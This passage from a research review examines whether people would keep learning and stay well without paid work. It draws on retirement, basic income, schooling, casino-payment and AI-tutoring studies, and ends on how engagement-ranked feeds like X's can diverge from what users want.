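A study of unemployed Australians supports each of them in part. Financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it could not show whether unstructured days cause distress or distressed people stop organising their days. European surveys also cast doubt on the idea that people need a job for company, since those without work often see friends and family as much as anyone else does, though they leave clubs and skip expensive outings when money is short.

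Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". They left basic income trials out of their review, partly because most participants still had to work, so they inferred this from other groups. Their conclusion fits the OpenResearch trial, in which recipients were no happier than the control group by the third year.

International surveys also suggest that money does not supply purpose. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a paper on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks), Stevenson shows that richer people and people in richer countries report higher life satisfaction, with no clear income at which satisfaction stops rising. But in a poll across 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning.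 That difference disappears after accounting for religious belief, so wealth probably doesn't take away meaning. In a Japanese government survey, a strong sense of purpose was much more closely linked to volunteering and community life than to income.

### Retirement

Retired people come closest to living as everyone might if work were automated and income guaranteed, and more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% felt much the same afterwards, 25% became less happy and then recovered, and 5% became steadily happier, often after leaving stressful jobs. It found no group that became permanently less happy, but its samples included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, so it may have missed some who fared worst.

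Retirement slightly lowers people's sense of purpose on average, but it often raises it for those leaving low-status or physically demanding jobs. Stevenson cites the same finding for workers on low incomes. Only some kinds of jobs provide a sense of purpose, and many people who would lose their jobs to machines do not have jobs that do.

The effect of retirement on mental ability is more worrying. People whose memory is failing may retire for that reason, so simply comparing retirees with workers would be misleading. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis instead compared countries whose policies encourage people to retire at different ages, regardless of their mental ability. They found that early retirement causes a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies confirmed this within the United States and Britain. The usual explanation is that mental abilities fade when people stop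 using them. The decline is larger in men.

The findings on satisfaction and mental ability are some of the best support for the argument, because together they suggest that a population can say it is satisfied while losing abilities it does not use. However, the evidence concerns people near the end of their working lives, and young adults might lose less or recover faster. The evidence also does not show that entertainment causes the loss, because other pastimes, such as gardening, may also lack the mental demands of a job.

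Some activities seem to protect retirees. Older people who volunteer have better cognitive health, more purpose and higher life satisfaction, and studies detect a benefit from as little as one hour a week. Healthy, energetic people are also more likely to volunteer, which probably explains part of the association. Hobbies, exercise and the arts are linked to similar benefits. Looking after grandchildren occasionally is associated with better mental health, but being their main carer is often associated with worse mental health.

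### Choice and dependence

Retirees and unemployed people both lack jobs, yet most retirees are doing well and most unemployed people are not. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people chose to stop working, whether they have found substitutes for work's latent benefits, and what their society expects and provides.

Across several groups, people who chose not to work fare better than people who had no choice. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they had to retire, because of illness, redundancy or family duties. They report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even when researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

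Choosing to stop working can also limit a person's other choices. Women who gave up paid work to raise children are very vulnerable financially if the marriage ends. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, and men's by 21%. A spouse without their own income also finds it harder to leave a marriage.

Citizens of the Gulf states similarly depend on their governments. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, and their jobs have offered better pay, more security and lighter workloads. Many young Gulf citizens have preferred to stay unemployed until they could get a government job. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but many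 held out for higher wages and some lacked the skills. When people protested against subsidy cuts, the authorities often repressed them.

Gulf citizens had jobs, so they are poor evidence about life without work. But they became less self-directed because they relied on a single provider, which shows that this can happen without entertainment causing it. The danger of that reliance became obvious only when the provider changed its terms.

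### Social expectations

A German study found that unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, even though their income and daily routine barely changed. Across Europe, depression among people without work fell by 23% when they passed their country's early retirement age and no longer had to feel ashamed of being fit to work but not working.

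Other studies support this reading. An analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment hurts people more in countries with a stronger norm that everyone should work. In Britain, it hurts people less when their partner is also out of work, or when many others in their household or region are, even though a new job is then harder to find. Losing work hurts men more than women, perhaps because men feel more pressure to have a job and have fewer recognised roles outside one.

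Government support matters as well as attitudes. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Workers' own savings affected how well they coped in the United States but not in Europe.

If nobody had a job, the stigma of unemployment might largely disappear, and the misery of today's unemployed would then be a poor guide to how people would fare. During the transition, while some people still had jobs, those without would face both the old expectation to work and the loss of their work. Less stigma would not remove every harm, since job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high.

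### From a few people to everyone

All these groups lived in economies where most people worked and skills still earned money, so the OpenResearch trial could not show what happens to learning when it no longer pays. The trial's payment was also far too small to live on comfortably and was due to stop after three years, so anyone who left work entirely would soon have needed to return, with a gap in their work history to explain. A larger, permanent payment would probably lead people to cut back more on work. It might also give them time for a long course of study that few would begin with only three years of guaranteed payments.

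The trials could not test what happens when everyone receives the money at once. A recipient who was free on a weekday afternoon still had friends at work. If millions of people were free at the same time, clubs, classes, sports teams and online games would all be easier to fill, but small trials cannot show which would grow most.

The ages of the people studied also limit this evidence. Lottery winners and retirees had formed their habits, skills and friendships in a world that rewarded work, and even the youngest OpenResearch participants were 21. Leventov's forecast is about children who grow up expecting that no one will ever pay for what they know. The closest group studied is young Gulf citizens waiting for government posts, but they still expected a job.

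Entertainment has also changed since these studies. The OpenResearch payments ended in October 2023, and Aguiar and colleagues studied the games of 2004 to 2015. Companies now have more to gain from competing for people's free time, and better tools for doing it. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, thinks that lost income will be easier to replace than lost meaning, partly because wages push people to do things that others value, while no comparable mechanism pushes them towards what would make their own lives worthwhile. Companies can also profit from capturing their attention.

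## Will people go on learning when learning no longer pays?

Leventov expects learning to decline because he thinks most people study difficult subjects to earn a living. If he is right, people should get more schooling when it pays better and less when it pays worse. Economists have found several cases in which the financial reward for schooling changed, or seemed to change, for reasons unrelated to the pupils. The amount of schooling pupils got changed in the expected direction, but by less than his forecast suggests.

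### Schooling and its financial reward

The clearest test comes from the Dominican Republic, where most boys left school after eighth grade, the last compulsory year. Jensen's *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010) describes a trial that began in 2001 with 2,250 eighth-grade boys at 150 schools. Interviewers asked the boys what they expected to earn in their thirties with and without secondary school. On average, the boys expected secondary school to raise their pay by 9%. The real difference was 41%, according to Jensen's survey of 1,500 households. At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewers told the boys the real figures after asking for their estimates.

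The boys who heard the figures raised their expectations, and over the next four years they completed 0.20 more years of school on average than the others. The gain was 0.33 years among boys from the better-off half of families and close to zero among boys from the poorer half. The poorer boys had revised their expectations by about as much, but their families presumably could not afford to keep them in school. The share of boys who finished secondary school rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

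The trial therefore supports the claim that pay matters, but the behaviour of boys who hadn't been told the real figures fits less well with the claim that pay is the main reason for going to school. The average boy expected secondary school to raise his earnings so little that, by Jensen's calculation, leaving at once was the better financial choice, and 42% of the boys expected no gain at all. Yet 55% of those who never heard the real figures went back the next year, and 30% finished. Differences in what boys expected to earn explained only 1% to 2% of the differences in how much schooling they got. That share is probably too low, because 14-year-olds find it hard to say precisely what they expect to earn. Even so, many of these boys must have stayed for other reasons, such as their parents' wishes or their friends, and those reasons don't require curiosity.

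Jensen left girls out of the study because most girls in his focus groups thought they would never have a job and would not guess their future earnings. A child who grows up after automation would have expectations closer to those girls' than to the boys'. Yet Dominican girls have long been more likely than boys to attend secondary school. Family expectations and marriage prospects may explain much of that, but those influences might not last in a world where nobody works.

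Evidence from India also links schooling to pay. Slides from the International Growth Centre (2014), a research organisation, list studies which found that schooling rose after the Green Revolution's new crops made education more valuable to farmers, and that enrolment rose by seven or eight percentage points when call centres opened around Bangalore.

A resource boom has the opposite effect, because it creates well-paid jobs that require little education. *Who Needs a Fracking Education?* (Cascio and Narayan, 2022) compared American labour markets with more and less shale oil and gas as fracking spread. Fracking raised the demand for less-educated men, and more teenage boys dropped out of high school. Without fracking, the dropout rate among boys in the average labour market studied would have been about one percentage point lower from 2011 to 2015.

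A fracking boom gives boys less reason to stay in school and also a reason to leave, because they can earn good money at once. Full automation would remove the financial reason to stay, but there would be no paid work to leave for. Much of the effect in the Dominican trial may also have come from a change in what boys thought they could earn by leaving. Those who heard the figures lowered their estimate of their pay without secondary school far more than they raised their estimate of their pay with it. Attendance could therefore hold up quite well after automation, especially if schools remain places to meet friends. None of these studies measured how hard pupils worked at school, so they don't show whether effort would hold up too.

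### Children in families with casino income

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina and began sharing part of the profits among all members of the tribe, whether or not they worked. Each adult received an average of about $6,000 a year in the early years. Researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about 350 of them American Indian, so they could see what happened to families when the payments began.

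*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compared children who were nine when the study began with those who were 13. The younger group spent six years of childhood in a home that received the payments, and the older group spent two. The study used children from families outside the tribe to account for other local changes. The four extra years of payments led to about one more year of education by the age of 21 in families that had been poor, but made no detectable difference in other families. Children whose families received payments also attended school about two and a half more days per quarter, or almost four more if the family had been poor, and their parents did not work less.

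The result is weaker because the tribe kept each child's share in a trust, which young people could collect at 18 if they had finished high school but otherwise only at 21. Akee and colleagues therefore compare the rise in graduation to the effect of a payment that depends on staying in school. The younger children had more years of payments saved up, so they also had a stronger incentive to graduate. It is harder to explain in this way why attendance rose at younger ages, or why parents and children got on better, which Akee and colleagues think is a likely reason for the gains.

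Other studies of windfalls have found different results. In parts of Norway, an oil boom raised family incomes in the 1970s and 1980s without affecting how much education children got. A study of American census data found that casinos on reservations raised high school dropout and reduced college enrolment. However, that study could not follow individuals, and many less-educated people moved to reservations after casinos opened, which could have produced the same pattern by itself.

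*Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries*, a review of older guaranteed-income experiments, mostly found insufficient evidence that the payments affected education. The exceptions included better reading among children in grades 4 to 6 in Gary, Indiana, and about 30% fewer missed school days among pupils in rural North Carolina. The OpenResearch payments, which went to adults, did not change how many degrees recipients earned.

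The Cherokee payments have continued long enough to test the prediction that losses will compound from parents to children. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* (Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) compared third-grade test scores in the three counties around the reservation between American Indian children whose mothers had grown up with ten years of payments and those whose mothers had none. Children whose mothers had received payments scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.28 higher in reading, roughly half a year of extra schooling. The mothers' own education and their later pregnancies explained about a fifth of the difference. The comparison adjusts for a steep fall in scores among other local children over the same years, so the payments narrowed the gap with those children without raising scores in absolute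 terms.

Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022) reported in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* that by age 30, people who had grown up with the payments also had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression and were in better financial health than their neighbours. The tribe spent the other half of the casino's profits on services such as health care, education and housing, which may account for some of the difference.

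In these studies, unearned income seems to encourage education among poor families, probably because it relieves strain at home. None of them suggests that it makes families give up on education. But, as in the cash trials, finishing school could still lead to a better job.

### Interest, rewards and effort

If learning earned nothing, people would need another reason to do it. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the most widely used account of such reasons, self-determination theory. It holds that people tend to enjoy an activity for itself when it satisfies three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice), competence (the sense of doing something well) and relatedness (the sense of connection to other people). The theory treats intrinsic motivation more as a response to circumstances, which schools and families can improve or spoil,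 than as a gift that a few people are born with, which is how Leventov tends to describe it.

*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument that finding, weighing and working through knowledge satisfies all three of the theory's needs, and that depending too much on AI threatens them. Many people now satisfy these needs at work, sometimes through tasks that AI does well. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 202 American workers rated 171 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI were more often ones that workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom.

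Rewards can weaken an existing interest. Psychologists call this the undermining effect. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) promised some nursery-school children who already liked to draw a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, when no certificate was offered, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had not been promised one.

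Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. When people expected money or prizes for an activity, the time they later chose to spend on it fell by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what they had to do to earn the reward. Praise increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations. The psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce dispute how general the harm is, and found that rewards can increase interest in tasks that people initially find dull. Both sides agree that rewards do little harm when people have little interest to begin with.

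In the experiments, people who had been rewarded for an activity did less of it after the reward stopped, which doesn't support the idea that people who had been paid to learn would rediscover a love of learning once the pay ended. Adults who trained for a career and then lost it to machines would be in the position of the children who had received a certificate. Children born later would be more like those who were promised nothing, and they might keep whatever interest they started with. That would help with drawing, which most small children enjoy, but much less with organic chemistry, which few people find interesting until they have put a lot of dull work into it.

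People also have mixed feelings about the work itself. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) describes how people and other animals usually take the easier of two ways to get the same thing, yet people climb mountains and do crosswords because these are hard, and value things more when they have worked for them. In one experiment in *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), people who had assembled a plain storage box offered about 60% more for it than people who received the same box ready-made. The effect disappeared when people did not finish the assembly.

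Learning a difficult subject takes effort from the start, but much of the satisfaction comes only when something is complete. A crossword takes half an hour, while a student of quantum mechanics may wait years to feel competent. Salaries, examinations and deadlines now keep people studying during that wait. Without them, someone who would be glad to have learned the subject might never begin it.

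### Chess after Deep Blue

Computers have been better than people at chess for almost 30 years, but people have kept playing. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a phone can beat any human player. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and had 10 million active members on a single day the following month. The daily figure is a better guide to how many people play, since many register and never return. Much of the growth came after 2020, with the pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so computers probably did not cause most of it, though they clearly did not prevent it.

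This is good evidence that a machine's superiority does not by itself make an intellectual pursuit pointless. Players compete with people of their own strength, and those contests are as close as ever. Some top players have felt differently. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and said that even the best human could no longer be number one.

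Chess is much weaker evidence about what happens when learning stops paying because, as Leventov pointed out, it hardly ever paid. Almost everyone who played in 1996 played for pleasure or status, so Deep Blue took away no one's livelihood. A better test would be a skill that many people learned for money and then could not sell. A commenter who replied to Leventov gave the example of the photographic darkroom, writing that developing prints by hand taught skills that photographers enjoyed, but that almost nobody does it now that computers do it better and more cheaply.

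Chess also has features that most subjects lack. A beginner can enjoy a game on the first day, each game ends quickly with a clear result, and a rating shows small improvements. Statistics or Latin could borrow some of these features, but a learner would still have to learn a lot before enjoying the subject. And 10 million people a day is only about one in 800 of the world's population, far below the 30% in Leventov's forecast.

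Status can sustain harder learning than chess, at least in a small group. Another commenter pointed out that elites once learned French, Greek or Latin to fit in. Leventov accepted the example of the nineteenth-century Russian aristocracy, who had guaranteed incomes and no need to work but still mastered French to fit in. He doubted that any social group still learns a language purely for status. A society without jobs would still have status, though, and people would have to compete for it by means other than a career.

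Chess players have also learned to use a stronger machine without letting it play for them. They analyse their games with a computer afterwards, but websites and tournaments ban computer help during play. Students face no such ban on AI unless a teacher imposes one.

### When AI does the practice

In most experiments on AI and learning, one group works on a task with an AI model and another works without it, and then both take a test without AI. The group that had AI usually does better on the task but often does worse on the test.

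*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. For about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect their learning, and some with no AI. In practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the protected version scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

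The protected version essentially removed the harm and more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but it did not make them better at maths than pupils who had practised alone. How well pupils do with AI is therefore a poor guide to how much they have learned. Pupils could easily mistake one for the other and believe that their homework was going well.

Adults who learn for their jobs show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 engineers to learn Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Most were junior, and all had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz. Anthropic, whose researchers carried out the study, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors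 in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The programmers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, about as well as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The study had only 52 people, so each subgroup was very small. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had little commercial reason to publish the result. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also concludes that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

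*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people also give up sooner after using AI. In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 problems with fractions. Some could use OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The model had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

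Those figures exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing any maths. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, which left a stronger control group. A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap in scores shrank, with 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. This is reasonably good evidence that ten minutes with AI makes people worse at fractions, but weak evidence that it makes them give up.

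In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group, and those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring it is unlikely to have improved anyone's fractions, since the control group worked under nearly the same conditions and scored much lower. More probably, people who chose to do the work themselves were better at it or more determined, and those who asked for answers were less so. The easy questions at the start would not have revealed this difference. Taking answers may therefore have done less damage than these scores suggest.

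The lower scores are most likely due to lack of practice. Someone who copies 12 answers has worked through 12 fewer problems than someone who solves them. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The philosopher John Dewey held that reflective thinking begins with a period of doubt, and a fluent answer could end that doubt before the thinking starts. They also cite work suggesting that students who are unprepared or unconfident gain least from AI. Students who already understand a problem ask specific questions, while those who don't tend to follow the AI down unproductive paths.

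Less controlled studies suggest the same. One is *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on maths students described by FutureEd, an American education think tank. One of the paper's researchers worries that students are making a "cognitive surrender" in writing and science too.

### When AI improves practice

AI can also make practice more effective, as two trials of tutoring show. In the earlier one, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help. They rose slightly less with the human tutors' hints than with ChatGPT's, but that difference could have been due to chance.

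In the second trial, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a good class built around group problem-solving. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. This is the strongest evidence for Sam Altman's hopes about AI tutors, but the students attended one of the most selective universities in the world and were taking the course for credit.

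The successful tutors avoid doing the exercise for the learner. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reaches the same conclusion about a very different group, disadvantaged pupils who had been doing badly at school. Its AI-supported mentoring programme barred the AI from giving answers and had it discuss strategy and reflection instead. The pupils became better at managing their own learning.

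A more powerful model may not make much difference to how much students learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis published in May 2026, found no significant difference in effects between ChatGPT's older and newer models, between subjects, or between shorter and longer courses. It had few studies in each category, so it could have missed real differences, and the models it covers are now well behind the best. Still, the result is plausible, because a tutor does not need to solve research problems to explain fractions. The design of the lesson and the learner's willingness to follow it probably matter more.

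Automation could undo the benefit by making people less willing to learn. In these trials, researchers decided which version of the AI people used. Outside a trial, a pupil can leave the tutor that gives hints and open a chatbot that gives the answer. Pupils who expect to need the skill for an exam or a job have a reason to stay with the tutor. In the second fractions experiment, where nobody's pay depended on getting anything right, most people with an assistant took the answers from it. After the assistant was removed, they still attempted most of the remaining problems, including difficult ones, for no extra money. They were much more willing to make an effort when they had no easy alternative.

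### Losing the reason to practise

Leventov's forecast is about people who never open an AI tutor. The experiments on AI assistance barely address this, because they give people a task and measure how well they do it, and few look at whether people want to continue.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did everyday office tasks, such as writing an email or thinking of ideas, with or without AI, and then did a different task alone. Those who had used AI produced better work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. They also found the second task less interesting and more boring than did people who had worked alone throughout, although they felt more in control than they had with AI.

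The drop in interest could be a brief contrast effect. Writing without help may seem tedious just after writing with it, as walking seems slow to someone who has just got off a bicycle. The experiments measured feelings within a single session, so they can't show whether people who use AI every day come to dislike thinking for themselves. The experiments also involved work that few people would do for fun, and someone who finds writing emails boring could still look forward to an evening class in astronomy.

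People may also lose the reason to practise long before machines have taken every job, because of what they hear about the future. Flood argues that repeatedly telling students AI will take all the jobs discourages them even if it is true, and that schools cannot create intrinsic motivation where there is none. He offers observation and opinion, not data. But Jensen's trial shows that a short conversation about pay can keep some boys in school longer, so discouraging news could plausibly lead some to leave earlier.

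Researchers do not yet know whether AI is already reducing what people learn across a whole population. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' records show which tasks people use AI for, but not whether they could do those tasks without it. Experiments measure what people can do alone, but only in small groups and for short periods. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skills, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

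To find out how many people would still try to learn when learning no longer pays, researchers would need to follow young people's beliefs about what each subject will earn them, as Jensen did, and see what they study as those beliefs change. They could start with subjects such as programming and translation, where AI already does much of the paid work. Students who choose a subject without expecting it to lead to a job would be the most informative.

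## How do engagement-optimised feeds work, and why can they beat what people say they want?

How much people study once work has ended will depend partly on what else competes for their time. More than five billion people already use social media, for over two hours a day on average, according to the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). The large platforms choose what to show each person by predicting what that person will do.

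Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want on reflection. A feed ranked by engagement follows revealed preferences. The argument about passive populations holds only if the two kinds of preference differ.

### How a feed chooses what to show

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed. It released a new version in January 2026, after Elon Musk promised to do so within seven days, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports. The notes that come with the code, xAI's *x-algorithm*, describe most of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

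1. The system gathers candidates. Some are posts from accounts the person follows, and others come from a search of the whole platform.
2. It adds information about each post, such as its language and how many people have already responded to it, and filters some posts out.
3. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, estimates how likely this person is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on.
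4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
5. The person sees the highest-scoring posts, and what they do next becomes data for later predictions.

In the past, engineers hand-picked many of a ranking system's features. X says the new version of its ranking system drops "every single hand-engineered feature" and instead uses each person's history to learn what they respond to.

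The weights in the fourth step strongly affect which posts rank highest. Under the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.135, or about 0.25. A provocative political post might have only a 4% chance of a like and the same 1% chance of a retweet, but a 3% chance of a reply. It scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.81, or 0.84, so it appears far above the photo even if nobody at the company prefers arguments to holiday photos.

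Some actions are better evidence of what a person wants than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", because it let people teach the feed what they disliked. It also welcomed the fact that Twitter did not seem to count a mere pause while scrolling. People slow down to look at posts they would never recommend, so a feed that rewards pauses fills up with such posts. The formula did count staying on a tweet for two minutes or more, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. TikTok's system, as journalists described it in 2021, predicted how long each person would watch a video as well as whether they would like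 it or comment, though watching takes no decision if the next video starts by itself.

The fifth step can defeat a company's own intentions. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

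Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence to correct its estimate. When the campaign showed them these videos, they watched, and the system learned to supply more. Their feeds did contain more related videos afterwards, which supports this account, but a week of staying up later may also have formed a habit. In either case, the campaign asked people to stop watching, and the system used their responses to predict what else they would watch.

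### A model of two selves

A feed can serve people badly even when the company only wants to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which begins with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

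The same mistake is easy to make with any system that learns from behaviour. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. It could correctly predict every biscuit its owner eats at midnight and keep buying biscuits the owner wishes were not in the house, and its accuracy would make this failure harder to notice.

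*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The person watches a series of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the extra videos the impulsive self is likely to watch. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

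Each video takes time that the person could have spent on something else, and the model can set the value of that time at 1. Three other numbers then describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of a video while the reflective self still wants more;
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more;
- *p* is the chance that a video makes the impulsive self carry on, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

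On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos, and each one leaves the person better off by *v* − 1. Once the reflective self wants no more, the impulsive self adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) videos. Each of these gives the person nothing, so it leaves them worse off by 1. The average session is therefore 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) videos long, and its average net value is (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

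Suppose that a wanted video is worth 3. Three people with different values of *q* and *p* can then watch the same number of videos and get very different amounts out of them:

| *q* | *p* | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A company that records only watch time cannot tell these people apart. It also cannot tell whether a change that lengthens sessions has made the videos more worthwhile or just harder to stop watching.

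If *p* rises from 4/5 to 5/6 for the person in the last row, they can expect to watch five extra videos and end up with a net loss of 1, so their reflective self stops opening the app. As the videos become more moreish, use therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, much as some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the level that maximises use leaves the person with a net value of exactly zero.

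Watch time can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. With *p* at zero, videos worth 3 each and a *q* of 0.5 produce a session of two videos with a net value of 4. Videos worth only 1.2 each, with a *q* of 0.9, produce a session of ten videos with a net value of 2. A company that maximises watch time would choose the second kind. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. However, if the videos were worth 0.9 each and *q* were 0.95, a session would run to 20 videos with a net value of −2, so the person would never start it.

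A strong pull is not always bad, because the videos that are hardest to leave may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose *q* is 0.5, and the value of a video rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The person is then best off when *p* is about 0.29, where a session lasts 2.4 videos and has a total value of 4.2. The company gets the most use when *p* is about 0.85, where a session lasts nearly eight videos and has a total value of zero to the person. Raising *p* benefits both the company and the person until it reaches about 0.29.

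A company could find out which kind of content it has by asking people. The person in the last row of the table would say they had meant to watch two videos, not six. The company could also survey people after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and very moreish. But companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to check when engagement is a safe guide.

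The model assumes people predict their own behaviour better than they do. In the model, the reflective self knows how sessions will go on average, so nobody keeps opening an app that does them more harm than good. In reality, people who underestimate their impulsive self could keep opening such an app. The model also leaves out habit and treats the feed as a fixed mixture of content that does not adapt as someone watches.

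It does suggest how a life without work might change the calculation. What a person gives up by watching a video depends on what they would otherwise have done. If long empty days halved the value of what they gave up, the session in the last row would be worth 3 instead of nothing, and they would open the app more readily. This would be a real gain for someone with nothing better to do, and a loss only compared with a life in which they had found something better.

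### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

The best evidence that people watch more than they want to comes from a 2020 experiment first reported in the working paper *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). Psychiatrists do not formally recognise social media addiction as a disorder. The economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of two things they can measure: habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, such as using it for longer than planned.

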